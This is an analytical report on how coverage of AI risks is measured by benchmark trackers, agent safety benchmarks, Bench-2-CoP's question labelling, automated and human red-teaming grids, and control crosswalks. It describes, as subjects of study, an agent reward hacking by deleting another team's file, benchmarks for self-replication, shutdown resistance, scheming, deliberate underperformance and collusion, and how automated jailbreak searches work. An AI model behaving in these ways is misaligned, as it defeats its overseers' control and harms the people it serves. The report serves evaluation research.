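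The other judgement concerns reward hacking, in which an AI agent finds a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system without doing the task properly. Gray Swan places its reward-hacking benchmark under loss of control. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a large file that another team was using. This conflicts with what people wanted, so it clearly matches the MIT subdomain, but it is less clear that people had lost control of the agent.

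The first rule is generous. The tracker has areas for chemical and biological risks but none for radiological or nuclear ones, and the EU code treats all four as a single risk. If a suite had to test every named part of a risk, the low figure on the EU list would fall to 1 of 4, or 25%.

Most doubtful MIT matches arise because a Gray Swan area is broader than the MIT subdomain or covers a different aspect of the same subject. A test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, may or may not catch false statements. The MIT subdomain on fraud covers people who use AI to manipulate others, while a test for dark patterns may look for a chatbot that manipulates its own user.

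Eleven MIT subdomains have no match. Six of them make up the whole domain of socioeconomic and environmental harm, and the others include AI welfare and multi-agent risks. Faisal reports that the tracker also tests for excessive token generation, or producing far more text than a task needs. This wastes electricity, so someone who wanted a higher score could arguably count it as environmental harm and raise the high figure to 14 of 24, or 58%.

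The tracker also covers more risk areas than most individual models on it have been tested in. In early December 2026, Gray Swan listed 16 results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra but only 8 for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. If each result belongs to one risk area, the Gemini model was tested in at most eight of the nine areas. Gray Swan had published reports on 78 models but had reward-hacking results for only 20.

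Gray Swan sells AI security services. One product attacks a customer's AI agents to find weaknesses, and another blocks harmful inputs and outputs. The company also runs private evaluations for AI developers, which it advertises in *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* as offering "systematic coverage" of hundreds of harm categories. It therefore benefits when buyers worry about the risks it tests for, and it may be ranking its own customers' models.

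According to the press release, Gray Swan pays for the public evaluations itself, keeps editorial control and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. It has also published poor results for a partner, NVIDIA, whose model was the easiest of 24 to break in a red-teaming contest in November 2026. But the company keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train on them, so outsiders cannot check whether each benchmark fits its risk area.

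### Agent benchmarks against ten risk categories

The same problem arises when researchers assess a whole field of benchmarks. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) examines 40 benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026. The paper compiles ten risk categories from earlier surveys and rates how well the benchmarks address each one.

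| Rating | Risk categories | Coverage if this rating is enough |
|---|---|---|
| High | Unsafe use of tools; multi-agent risks; memory and state; privacy and data | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Moderate to high | Autonomy and control | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Moderate | Direct misuse; indirect prompt injection; goal misalignment | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Low | Effects on the surrounding environment, such as physical damage or compromised software suppliers | 9 of 10 (90%) |
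| Very low | Robustness and reliability | 10 of 10 (100%) |

Coverage of the ten categories therefore ranges from 40% to 100%, depending on the rating required to count a category as covered. The 100% figure would be especially misleading because Li and colleagues describe robustness as "effectively unbenchmarked". That category includes agents that act on invented information or behave safely in one situation but not in an equivalent one.

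The survey also shows that lists and benchmarks can cover different subjects. Few documents in the MIT repository mention multi-agent risks, but Li and colleagues rate benchmark coverage of those risks as high. Discrimination is common in the MIT documents but is not one of the ten agent categories, so a suite could cover all ten without testing for it.

Even a high rating can hide narrow testing. Of the 40 benchmarks, 34 use simplified, isolated environments, and only five use more realistic ones, such as live websites or real software tools running in isolation. Twenty-four measure safety without checking whether the agent can still do useful work, so an agent that refused every request could get an excellent score. Only six focus on dangers that arise from the agent's own tendencies, such as resisting shutdown.

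Li and colleagues also ran 12 models on four of the benchmarks, which together covered three of the ten categories, to see whether the benchmarks ranked the models similarly. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.10, which gave no evidence of agreement. This is a small check, with only four benchmarks, but it suggests that a model's good result in one covered category is weak evidence about the others.

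### Should a general list be used to judge a specialised suite?

Makers of specialised suites can object that a general list is the wrong standard for their work. A suite that tests only for help with chemical weapons might cover 1 of the 24 MIT subdomains, or 4%, and still be the best test of that danger. Its makers could raise the score to 100% by adding one superficial test for each of the other 23 subdomains, but this would not improve the chemical tests and might take time away from them.

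The objection is right about the suite, because a chemical weapons test doesn't need to cover discrimination. It is more useful to measure how well the test covers the ways someone might seek help with chemical weapons, and a list of those ways would be a better denominator than the MIT taxonomy.

The objection fails once someone uses the suite to support a general claim of safety, as the tracker's results show. Faisal reports that the seven models with the lowest rates of reward hacking all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, while Google's newest models had rates between 8.0% and 19.5%. But Google's newest models were among the most resistant to indirect prompt injection. A buyer who treated the reward-hacking results as a ranking of overall safety could choose a model that is easier to hijack.

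A developer might object to using a general list, even for a general claim, because no test of a model can measure risks such as job losses or competition between developers. That is a good reason to narrow the claim to risks that model testing can reveal. Without the six subdomains for socioeconomic and environmental harm, the tracker would cover between 6 and 13 of the remaining 18, or 33% to 72%. The developer can fairly report this higher range if it names the six excluded subdomains next to the percentage and does not present the result as coverage of AI risks in general.

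## How much depends on matching tests to risks and counting them?

Coverage can vary widely even when the risk list and tests are fixed. *Bench-2-CoP*, a study of six benchmarks by Prandi and colleagues, reports 88.2% coverage of harmful manipulation, one of the EU code's four systemic risks. Coverage falls to 0.3% if only the questions about manipulation, persuasion or deception count.

### How Bench-2-CoP matched questions to risks

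Prandi and colleagues collected 194,955 questions from six benchmarks that developers often cite when they release a model. Their list came from the EU code and had 13 capabilities (things a model can do, such as hacking) and nine propensities (things it tends to do, such as stating falsehoods). They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label each question with every capability or propensity that applied. A capability or propensity could apply if the question tested it directly, if a correct answer required it, or if it was the question's main concern.

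The code does not state which capabilities and propensities belong to which systemic risk, so the researchers made a second mapping by hand. They assigned five labels to harmful manipulation:

| Label | Times assigned |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Processing multiple modalities, such as text and images | 9,502 |
| Misalignment with human intent | 813 |
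| Manipulation, persuasion or deception | 642 |
| **Total** | **171,846** |

Hallucination and bias account for 94% of the total. The researchers reasoned that false content and stereotypes can both help a manipulator. But most of the hallucination labels come from MMLU, a benchmark of academic and professional exam questions, where any wrong answer to a factual question counted as a hallucination. A wrong answer on a chemistry exam is weak evidence of whether a model could persuade a pensioner to hand over their savings.

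The 88.2% figure is 171,846 labels divided by 194,955 questions. One question can have several labels, so the figure is also not a share of questions, and coverage can exceed 100%. BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, has 58,492 questions but 59,818 labels that count towards manipulation, or 102%.

Counting each question once, between 156,864 and 172,633 questions across the six benchmarks, or 80% to 89%, have at least one of the five labels. This range comes from adding up the lower and upper limits for each benchmark. The lower limit is the count for the most common label, and the upper limit is the sum of all five counts or the number of questions in the benchmark, whichever is smaller. Double counting therefore explains little of the high figure, which results mainly from the decision to treat hallucination and bias as evidence about manipulation.

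### The other three systemic risks

The same problem affects the other three risks, though their reported coverage is far lower. The table compares each reported figure with the coverage found by counting only the most direct labels. For loss of control, those labels are autonomy, self-reasoning, evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, and AI research.

| Systemic risk | All labels counted | Reported coverage | Most direct labels | Coverage from those alone |
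|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 | 0.3% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 | Under 0.01% |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 | 0.02% |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 16 | Under 0.01% |

Of the 844 labels for loss of control, 813 are for misalignment with human intent. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that the questions with this label mostly test knowledge of ethical theories and come from MMLU's philosophy exams. A model could explain utilitarianism perfectly and still deceive the people supervising it. Without the misalignment labels, only 31 remain: 15 for power-seeking, 11 for self-reasoning and 5 for autonomy.

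Some labels count towards more than one risk. The 813 misalignment labels appear under both manipulation and loss of control, and 1,353 labels for lawlessness appear under both cyber offence and weapons. This can be reasonable, since one weakness may contribute to several harms, but it means the four percentages cannot be added together.

### Labels that do not fit the questions

The number of labels for processing multiple modalities overstates how well the tests cover models that handle images, sound and video. There are 9,502 of these labels, 81% of all the capability labels, but 6,649 of them come from MMLU, whose questions are entirely text. The language model assigned the label to questions that merely mention something visual, such as a geometry problem that describes a diagram in words. Prandi and colleagues point out this problem, but they keep the labels in their totals, including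 the total for harmful manipulation.

A second group of labels looks doubtful, though the researchers do not question it. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. In the breakdown by benchmark, 1,852 of them are labeled as testing a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, while no questions in the other five benchmarks have that label. Exactly 1,852 of the exam's questions also have the hallucination label.

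An academic exam is unlikely to contain so many tests of harmful intent, and the identical counts suggest a mistake in the labelling or the tables. The model labelled the researchers' worked example from the exam, a puzzle about pushing a boulder to a goal, only as long-term planning. Without the harmful-use labels, the reported coverage of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would fall from 1.7% to 0.8%.

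### How reliable were the coders?

To check the language model's labels, five researchers labelled a sample of 597 questions. Prandi and colleagues then measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two coders would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Suppose two people each label 10 out of 100 questions as privacy tests. If they chose at random, they would still agree on about 82, nearly all of them questions that neither labelled. If they actually agree on 90, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. The raw agreement of 90% makes the coding look much more reliable than it is.

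Gemini 2.5 Flash reached a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, which are high by the usual standards. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored between 0.67 and 0.77. The researchers chose Gemini because it did best on this sample, so its scores may be slightly inflated. It still missed 24% of the capability labels the experts had given, and 22% of the capability labels it assigned were not among theirs.

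Agreement between the experts and the model also doesn't show that the labels are right. Both followed the same three rules, so they could agree on a loose reading of a category and both be wrong about what a question tests. Only about 120 of the 597 questions had two independent human coders, and the account of the expert coding gives no figure for how often those coders agreed.

Overall kappa values are even less informative about rare categories. The model found 17 questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, 16 of them in MMLU. The experts' sample included 317 of MMLU's 115,700 questions, so it probably contained none of the 16. The model could have been very poor at recognising such questions without visibly affecting its kappa.

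### Pooled counts or averages?

The first version of Bench-2-CoP emphasised that 53.7% of the questions tested hallucination and 28.9% tested discriminatory bias. The second version gave 61.6% for hallucination and 31.2% for unreliable performance. The first two figures are percentages of all the questions pooled together, while the second two are averages of the percentages within each of the six benchmarks.

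| Benchmark | Subject | Questions | Hallucination | Bias | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Academic and professional exams | 115,700 | 77% | 1% | 24% |
| BBQ | Social stereotypes | 58,492 | 7% | 93% | 1% |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 10,962 | 83% | 2% | 7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Difficult reasoning tasks | 6,511 | 36% | Under 1% | 73% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert academic questions | 2,500 | 74% | Under 1% | 74% |
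| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 790 | 93% | 7% | 7% |
| **All questions pooled** | | **194,955** | **53.7%** | **28.9%** | **18.6%** |
| **Average of the six** | | | **61.6%** | **17.2%** | **31.2%** |

Pooling gives MMLU 59% of the weight because it has 59% of the questions. Averaging across the six benchmarks gives it one sixth, the same as TruthfulQA, which has fewer than 1% as many questions. With averaging, bias falls from second place to third because nearly all the bias questions are in BBQ, which is only one of the six benchmarks.

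Averaging prevents one huge benchmark from dominating the result, but the average still depends on what counts as one benchmark. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of 23 tasks. If each task counted as a separate benchmark, and the tasks were similar in size, the average for hallucination would fall from 61.6% to about 41%.

Neither method measures how well the questions test a risk. TruthfulQA's questions are designed specifically to draw out falsehoods, while MMLU's test hallucination only incidentally. If hallucination labels counted only for TruthfulQA, the pooled share would drop from 53.7% to 0.4%.

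### What does zero coverage mean?

Prandi and colleagues found no questions on three capabilities central to loss of control: evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, and AI research. They also found none on the propensities of AI systems to collude or coordinate poorly with each other.

They argue that the zeros for the three capabilities would hold despite significant labelling error, but the experts' sample cannot establish this. When a random sample of *n* items contains no examples of something, its true share could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. For 597 questions, that is 0.5%, or nearly 1,000 questions in the full set. The zeros are still believable because the six benchmarks mostly test knowledge, reasoning and bias, so there is little reason to expect them to contain questions about evading oversight.

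The bigger limitation is the choice of benchmarks. The researchers picked those that developers disclose most often, because they wanted to compare public evidence with the EU code. They left out public tests designed for dangerous capabilities and confidential evaluations by outside organisations such as METR and Apollo. Their result is strong evidence that these six benchmarks cannot support a claim to have tested for loss of control, but it does not show that nobody tests for it.

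Li and colleagues describe six benchmarks for autonomy and control, all from 2025 or 2026:

- **RepliBench** has 86 tasks that test whether an agent can copy itself to other computers, including by stealing its own model weights.
- **AgentMisalignment** tests for avoiding oversight, resisting shutdown, seeking power and deliberately underperforming.
- **SHADE-Arena** gives an agent a hidden harmful goal to pursue while it appears to do ordinary work under supervision.
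- **PropensityBench** uses 5,874 scenarios to test whether a model would use dangerous capabilities if it had them.
- **Scheming Propensity** looks for self-preservation, attempts to gain resources and efforts to protect the agent's own goals.
- **Shutdown Resistance** tests whether models interfere with attempts to turn them off, using more than 100,000 trials on 13 models.

The same survey includes collusion benchmarks such as ColludeBench, which tests for secret cooperation between agents in markets and auctions. So at least three of the five subjects on which Prandi and colleagues found nothing do have dedicated tests. None of the six autonomy benchmarks is designed to measure how well a model can do AI research.

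Adding one of these benchmarks to the original six would change some measures much more than others. Suppose all 86 RepliBench tasks were labeled as self-replication. The pooled share for that label would rise from zero to 0.04%, while the average across benchmarks would rise from zero to 14%, because one benchmark in seven would be entirely about self-replication. The number of capabilities and propensities with at least one question would rise from 17 to 18 out of 22, or from 77% to 82%.

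A dedicated test does not settle whether a model is dangerous. All six autonomy benchmarks run in simplified, isolated environments. In Scheming Propensity, removing a single tool cut the scheming rate from 59% to 3%. A developer could therefore test for scheming and find almost none because of one detail in the set-up. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews such research and finds growing support for some properties relevant to loss of control but mixed evidence for others. It also warns against attributing human-like strategies to AI systems without a sound theory and rigorous controls.

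### Three mappings of the same two risks

Researchers also disagree about which tests are evidence for a risk. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, matched 19 public benchmarks to the EU code's four systemic risks. They first linked each benchmark to specific harms, with help from the MIT repository, and then linked the harms to the four risks. Vanschoren had earlier given examples of benchmarks for each risk. The two sets of choices differ greatly from each other and from those of Prandi and colleagues:

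| Mapping | Evidence on harmful manipulation | Evidence on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Prandi and colleagues | Mostly questions about facts and social bias | Mostly exam questions about ethical theory |
| Vanschoren | Tests of persuasion and deception, but also of truthfulness and hate speech | The length of task that an AI agent can complete by itself |
| Emmerson and colleagues | Eleven tests, including persuasion, political content and attitudes to human rights | One set of questions about whether the model wants power, resources or survival |

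All three mappings list some evidence under loss of control, so each would score 4 out of 4 on the EU list if any evidence counted. But knowing ethical theory, completing long tasks and claiming not to want power are different things. A model could say it doesn't want power and still resist shutdown when it had the chance.

The manipulation tests raise similar doubts. The EU code covers manipulation that distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large groups or important decision-makers. One of the eleven tests fits this well, because it has the model play a persuader with an unethical goal. Others measure how favourably the model rates political leaders, or whether it notices that a famous quotation has the wrong author. These may reveal a bias or weakness that a manipulator could use, but they do not test whether the model can manipulate anyone.

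Emmerson and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable experts may disagree about which benchmarks provide the best evidence, and that coverage is uneven. They also display some tests without including them in the grade. For example, they list InjecAgent, a test of indirect prompt injection, under cyber offence but do not count it because it does not measure cyber offence risk directly.

### Checks on a published mapping

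To check the mapping, a reader needs to know which label each test received and why. Emmerson and colleagues publish their data and code so that others can change the mapping and rerun the results. Prandi and colleagues publish the instructions they gave to the language model, which show how broad the labelling rules were. Readers may still not understand what is published. When Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to try their public dashboard, only 10 reported understanding what its scores do not represent.

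Two people should label the tests independently before discussing them, and the report should give their agreement for each category along with the number of items. In the survey by Li and colleagues, the first author rated how well each benchmark covered each risk, and three language models then checked the ratings for mistakes. They suggested no change to 99.1% of the ratings. The researchers warn that this figure probably overstates reliability, because the models reviewed existing ratings instead of producing their own.

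Emmerson and colleagues report a kappa of 0.82 between two people who graded models' answers. That figure doesn't measure agreement on matching benchmarks to risks. For loss of control, the two graders agreed perfectly, but on only five answers.

**Does the total count tests or labels?** If a test can have several labels, the report should give the number of different tests for each risk. If it gives only label counts, a reader can calculate upper and lower limits, such as the 80% to 89% for harmful manipulation.

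**Does the result survive a different threshold?** The table applies six thresholds to the 22 capabilities and propensities in Bench-2-CoP, using the researchers' own labels:

| Questions needed to count as covered | Categories covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 of 22 | 77% |
| 10 | 16 of 22 | 73% |
| 20 | 13 of 22 | 59% |
| 100 | 12 of 22 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 6 of 22 | 27% |
| 10,000 | 3 of 22 | 14% |

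No threshold for the number of tests is right for every category, since 20 realistic tests of self-replication could be worth more than 1,000 exam questions. A threshold can also concern a test's purpose. Li and colleagues found seven benchmarks that touch on the robustness of AI agents, but that category counts as not covered if a benchmark must focus on it.

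## When has a red team covered a risk?

Testers can look for every harm on a list and still leave most ways of causing those harms untried. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated red-teaming system for AI assistants that keep files and memories between tasks. Its benchmark of 330 attacks includes all nine of the paper's risk categories and all twelve of its attack strategies, so it covers 100% of either list. But the paper also distinguishes two stages of an attack and five places where an attacker can plant instructions. That makes 1,080 combinations (9 × 12 × 2 × 5), of which the 330 attacks cover at most 31%.

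A red team's coverage can be measured against at least two lists. One lists the harms that testers try to bring about, such as help with fraud, and the other lists the ways they try, such as asking directly or setting up a role play. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes these as what harmful behaviour an attack draws out and how it does so.

### How the combinations multiply

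Results can also depend on the language, the kind of user, the tools the model can use and the length of the conversation. A red team that tests 20 harms with 10 approaches in 5 languages has 1,000 combinations, usually called cells. Adding 3 kinds of user, 2 tool settings and 3 conversation lengths multiplies the total by 18, to 18,000.

Now suppose the team holds only 20 conversations, one for each harm, and rotates through the approaches and languages as it goes. It could report any of these figures:

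| What the team counts | Covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Harms | 20 of 20 | 100% |
| Approaches | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| Languages | 5 of 5 | 100% |
| Pairs of harm and approach | 20 of 200 | 10% |
| Combinations of harm, approach and language | 20 of 1,000 | 2% |

A team may not need to test every cell. Some combinations make little sense, and a weakness in one cell often appears in its neighbours. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) presents an automated method based on the idea that a prompt that works for one harm may work for another after small changes.

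### How automated red-teaming fills a grid

Rainbow Teaming sorts prompts into a grid with ten risk categories along one side and ten attack styles along the other. Each of the 100 cells holds the most effective prompt found so far. The program repeats four steps:

1. It picks a prompt from the grid and a cell to aim for, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak.
2. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell's risk category and attack style.
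3. The model under test answers the new prompt.
4. Another language model compares this answer with the one that the cell's current prompt produced. The grid keeps the prompt that drew the more unsafe answer.

In methods of this kind, coverage usually means the share of cells filled. After 2,000 rounds, Rainbow Teaming had a prompt in each of the 100 cells, and about 92% of the prompts drew unsafe answers from two small Llama models of the time.

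A filled cell is evidence about a risk only if its label is correct. The program put each rewritten prompt in the cell that the rewriting model had been told to write for, without checking that the prompt belonged there. One of the two automated graders, GPT-4, also counted any unsafe answer as a successful attack, whatever harm it involved, so an answer about violence could count as a success in a cell for self-harm. The other grader, Llama Guard, counted only answers that matched the cell's category.

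Later methods kept the grid but adapted it. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) stored many prompts per cell and collected about 10,400 against one model, where Rainbow Teaming kept 100. The percentage of cells filled would not reflect this extra evidence. *T-MAP* (2026) extended the approach to AI agents that use tools such as email. *Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) replaced both axes with features of phrasing, namely how indirect a request is and how much authority the user claims.

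| Study | Axes of the grid | Cells |
|---|---|---|
| Samvelyan and colleagues | 10 risk categories × 10 attack styles | 100 |
| *T-MAP* | 8 risk categories × 8 attack styles | 64 |
| Munshi and colleagues | 25 levels of indirectness × 25 levels of authority | 625 |
| Li, Hu and colleagues | 9 risk categories × 12 strategies × 2 stages × 5 places | 1,080 |

Two other methods have no axis for harms. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) labels its cells by attack strategy and text encoding, and relies on an existing benchmark for harm categories. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) drops the grid and groups prompts by the similarity of their text, so it has no fixed number of cells from which to calculate a percentage.

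### Whoever picks the axes picks the denominator

Munshi and colleagues' grid has 625 cells, and prompts that all sought the same harm could fill every one. Their graders scored each answer on ten kinds of harm, but the grid keeps only the highest score. The 72% coverage on this grid therefore refers to ways of phrasing a request.

A grid with an axis for harms omits any harm missing from the list that supplied the axis. Wang and colleagues took their 14 risk categories from Llama Guard 3, a program that classifies unsafe text. Twelve of the 14 cover the same subjects as AILuminate's twelve hazards, and the other two are false information about elections and abuse of tools that run code. A red team that filled every cell would still not test for unfair loan decisions or loss of control.

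The list of approaches varies just as much. *AutoPI* (2026), a paper on attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads, points out that earlier studies each measured diversity over their own set of strategies. Two teams could therefore both report 90% coverage even if their sets had few strategies in common.

Red teamers interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) said that attacks based on published categories became less useful when defenders learned the categories in advance and strengthened the system against them. Users benefit if the protection is real, but testing every category may then mostly measure the defences that developers already thought to build.

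### Assigning human testers to harms and groups

Human testers who choose their own attacks tend to return to familiar or easy ones. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind method meant to prevent this by giving each tester a specific assignment. A program generated instructions that named a rule to make the model break, how hard to push and a use case, such as looking for information. For hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions also named a group defined by race, gender or both. In January 2024, 225 testers produced 8,360 English conversations with one of the company's models.

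The assignments spread attacks evenly across the races, genders and combinations of the two that they named, except for three labels for which the team could not recruit enough people: non-binary, Asian and male, and Hispanic and male.

The evidence that STAR covers more ground overall is weaker. Weidinger and colleagues sorted conversations into 20 topics, using samples from STAR, two earlier red-teaming exercises and a set of real conversations that users had flagged as undesirable. The shares below come from their counts.

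| Source of conversations | Share in its three largest topics | Share in the two topics users flagged most |
|---|---|---|
| STAR | 56% | 1% |
| Anthropic's red-teaming exercise | 52% | 1% |
| Public exercise at the DEF CON hacking conference | 43% | 1% |
| Conversations flagged by users | 55% | 44% |

STAR was slightly more concentrated than the two exercises with open-ended instructions. Its largest topics were the ones the team had assigned, so the method let the team control where testers looked but did not broaden the search. Users flagged answers most often both on advice and recommendations and on software and image analysis, two topics that all three exercises barely covered. The gap between what users flagged and what testers covered is large, although some flagged answers may have been merely unhelpful and differences in writing style may have affected the sorting.

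STAR also gives a reason to test combinations of race and gender. The model was no more likely to produce hate speech or stereotypes about one race or gender than another, but it was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men. A team that tested race and gender separately could have marked both as covered and missed this difference.

A reliable result for every combination requires a sample that grows with the product of the numbers of categories, so Weidinger and colleagues limited the number of groups. Results also depend on who grades the conversations. Graders who belonged to the targeted group judged that the model had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of conversations, compared with 41% for graders outside it.

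### What should a report on red-teaming disclose?

A report that lists only the harms tested leaves out much of what determined the result. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. Some told testers only to make the AI behave badly, while others named a single risk and divided it into subcategories. Time limits ran from thirty minutes to two weeks. Some published reports mention red-teaming without describing the instructions.

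To measure how much a red team's instructions matter, Feffer and colleagues rewrote five real sets of instructions, with each version naming one of three kinds of harm at one of three levels of detail. An AI attacker followed each of the 45 versions against five models, making 22,500 attacks in total. Against GLM-5.2, the largest of the five models, 13.9% of attacks succeeded when the instructions named physical harm in general, but only 5.3% succeeded when they named one specific and severe physical harm. A report could say that either exercise tested for physical harm.

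Across all the attacks, changing the kind of harm typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, and changing the model by about 1.31. The main experiment used one attacker and one automated grader, but the main patterns held when the team repeated it with a more capable model as attacker and as target. Feffer and colleagues conclude that risk coverage is "a design decision rather than a discovery", and that a red-team exercise can't establish the absence of harms that testers were never told to look for.

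They recommend publishing the instructions, or at least describing their main features where the full text could help attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds other details that can change which risks a red team finds, including who was on the team, how many rounds of attack it ran and which tools the model had. A useful statement of scope would give all of these, along with the languages tested.

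### Attempted, failed or shown to be rare

A tick in a cell can mean that someone tried an attack, that an attack succeeded, or that testers have good evidence that attacks rarely succeed. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, make a similar distinction and count each kind of coverage separately. The results of Munshi and colleagues show how far the first two can diverge:

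| Model | Cells attempted, out of 625 | Cells with a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 (63%) | 370 (59%) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 (36%) | 146 (23%) |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 (72%) | 0 |

The model with the highest coverage had no recorded failures, and the model with the lowest had 146 failures. Filling more cells also does not always mean finding more failures. On GPT-OSS-20B, another search method with the same budget filled 63% of the grid but found failures in only 73 cells.

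The count of failures also depends on the cut-off the researchers chose, which was a harmfulness score above 0.5. GPT-5-Mini's scores never passed 0.50, but they averaged 0.47, so with a cut-off of 0.4, most of its filled cells would have counted as failures. The failure count for agents in *T-MAP* also depends on what counts as a failure. On average, the attacks fully achieved their harmful goal in 58% of cells, but the agent refused outright in only 12.5%. In the remaining cells, the agent tried to act and either hit an error or did only part of the harm.

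Showing that failure is rare takes repeated trials. If a model fails at a true rate *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If the failure rate is 3%, the chance of seeing no failures in 100 trials is 0.97^100, or just under 5%. A tester who sees no failures in 100 trials can therefore put the rate below about 3%, the same 3 ÷ *n* limit that applied to the zeros in Bench-2-CoP. That could still mean up to 30,000 failures in a million similar conversations. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

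Running 100 trials in each of the invented red team's 1,000 cells would take 100,000 conversations. Even then, if every cell had a true failure rate of 3%, about 48 cells would, by chance, show no failures.

The 3% limit holds only for the kinds of requests the tester sampled. Testing 100 direct requests in English sets no limit on the failure rate for requests in Swahili or for long conversations. The limit also requires independent trials, so 100 rewordings of a single prompt don't establish it. If the tester instead draws 100 conversations at random from the whole grid, the limit applies to the average across cells, and 30 of the 1,000 cells could still fail every time. Attackers can also try more than once. If each independent attempt has a 3% chance of success, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has a 46% chance of succeeding at least once.

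High coverage does not limit how bad the worst untested cell may be. Shihab and Afrin simulated a grid of 576 cells with known severities, where the worst cell scored 1, and assumed that every cell the search reached was then almost completely repaired. The worst remaining cell scored 0.95 at both 55% and 82% coverage, and 0.62 at 96%.

They also proved that no percentage below 100% can by itself guarantee a milder worst case. A guarantee would require knowing how closely every possible attack resembles one already tested, and how sharply severity can change between similar attacks. The real systems they tested were models that grade the steps of mathematical solutions, but the proof applies to any grid of this kind.

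### Many scores can hold few independent results

Scores for many risk categories can look like more evidence than they are when they mostly measure the same thing. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in August 2026, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues tested 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. They used a statistical method from educational testing that estimates how difficult each question is and how well it separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones.

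Three underlying factors explained 77% of the differences between models:

- how strictly a model refuses requests
- how truthful it is
- how it handles harm that depends on context

This part of the analysis used the 134 models with complete data and did not establish whether two or three factors fit best. One factor explained 47% of the variance, and two explained 69%.

Two of the benchmarks, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, ranked models similarly, with a correlation of 0.89. Both correlated negatively with a benchmark that rewards answering harmless requests that look dangerous. A model could therefore raise its scores on several safety tests by refusing more requests of every kind.

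The study analysed whole benchmarks, so applying it to risk categories is an inference, but the same reasoning holds. If twelve category scores all rise when a model becomes more cautious, they are closer to one piece of evidence about its safety than to twelve.

Extra categories can still help testers locate particular failures, because two models with equal overall safety scores can fail on different questions. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found 41 pairs of models that a 40-question test could not distinguish on any of the benchmarks. Within these pairs, the two models' answers were still graded differently on a median of 1,052 of about 5,000 questions.

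Benchmarks often claim to cover more than their questions test. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examines 26 benchmarks and identifies 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users. Its scoring system, BenchRisk, gives benchmarks points for precautions against these problems. Comprehensiveness was among the weakest areas, and no benchmark scored above 59 out of 100 on it. AIR-Bench scored 43, even though it covers all 314 categories of the risk list it is based on.

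One of the 57 problems is a task defined so broadly that no test could reasonably cover it, and 16 of the 26 benchmarks had no precaution against this problem. The scores are based on expert judgement, and some of the BenchRisk team also worked on AILuminate, which came first overall. McGregor and colleagues propose an easy remedy: a benchmark's makers can state a scope no wider than what their prompts rigorously cover.

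## What does coverage mean for controls, standards and company reports?

A risk usually counts as covered by a set of controls once someone has matched at least one of them to it, even if nobody has switched that control on. In the worked example below, a company can truthfully report 75% coverage when it has evidence of a working control for only 15% of its risks.

### How a crosswalk becomes a percentage

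The makers of a control framework (a published set of controls) often support it with a crosswalk, a table with a row for each risk or requirement on another list. Coverage is the share of rows with at least one control.

A coverage figure can depend heavily on how partial matches are counted. Saxton (2026), in *NIST AI RMF 1.0*, matched a self-published set of controls to the 72 items in NIST's general framework for managing AI risk. The controls met 47 items directly and the other 25 only in part. Coverage is 65% if only direct matches count, 83% if partial matches count as half, and 100% if they count in full. The items are instructions to an organisation, such as documenting its legal duties, so even the 100% figure measures coverage of NIST's instructions rather than of AI risks.

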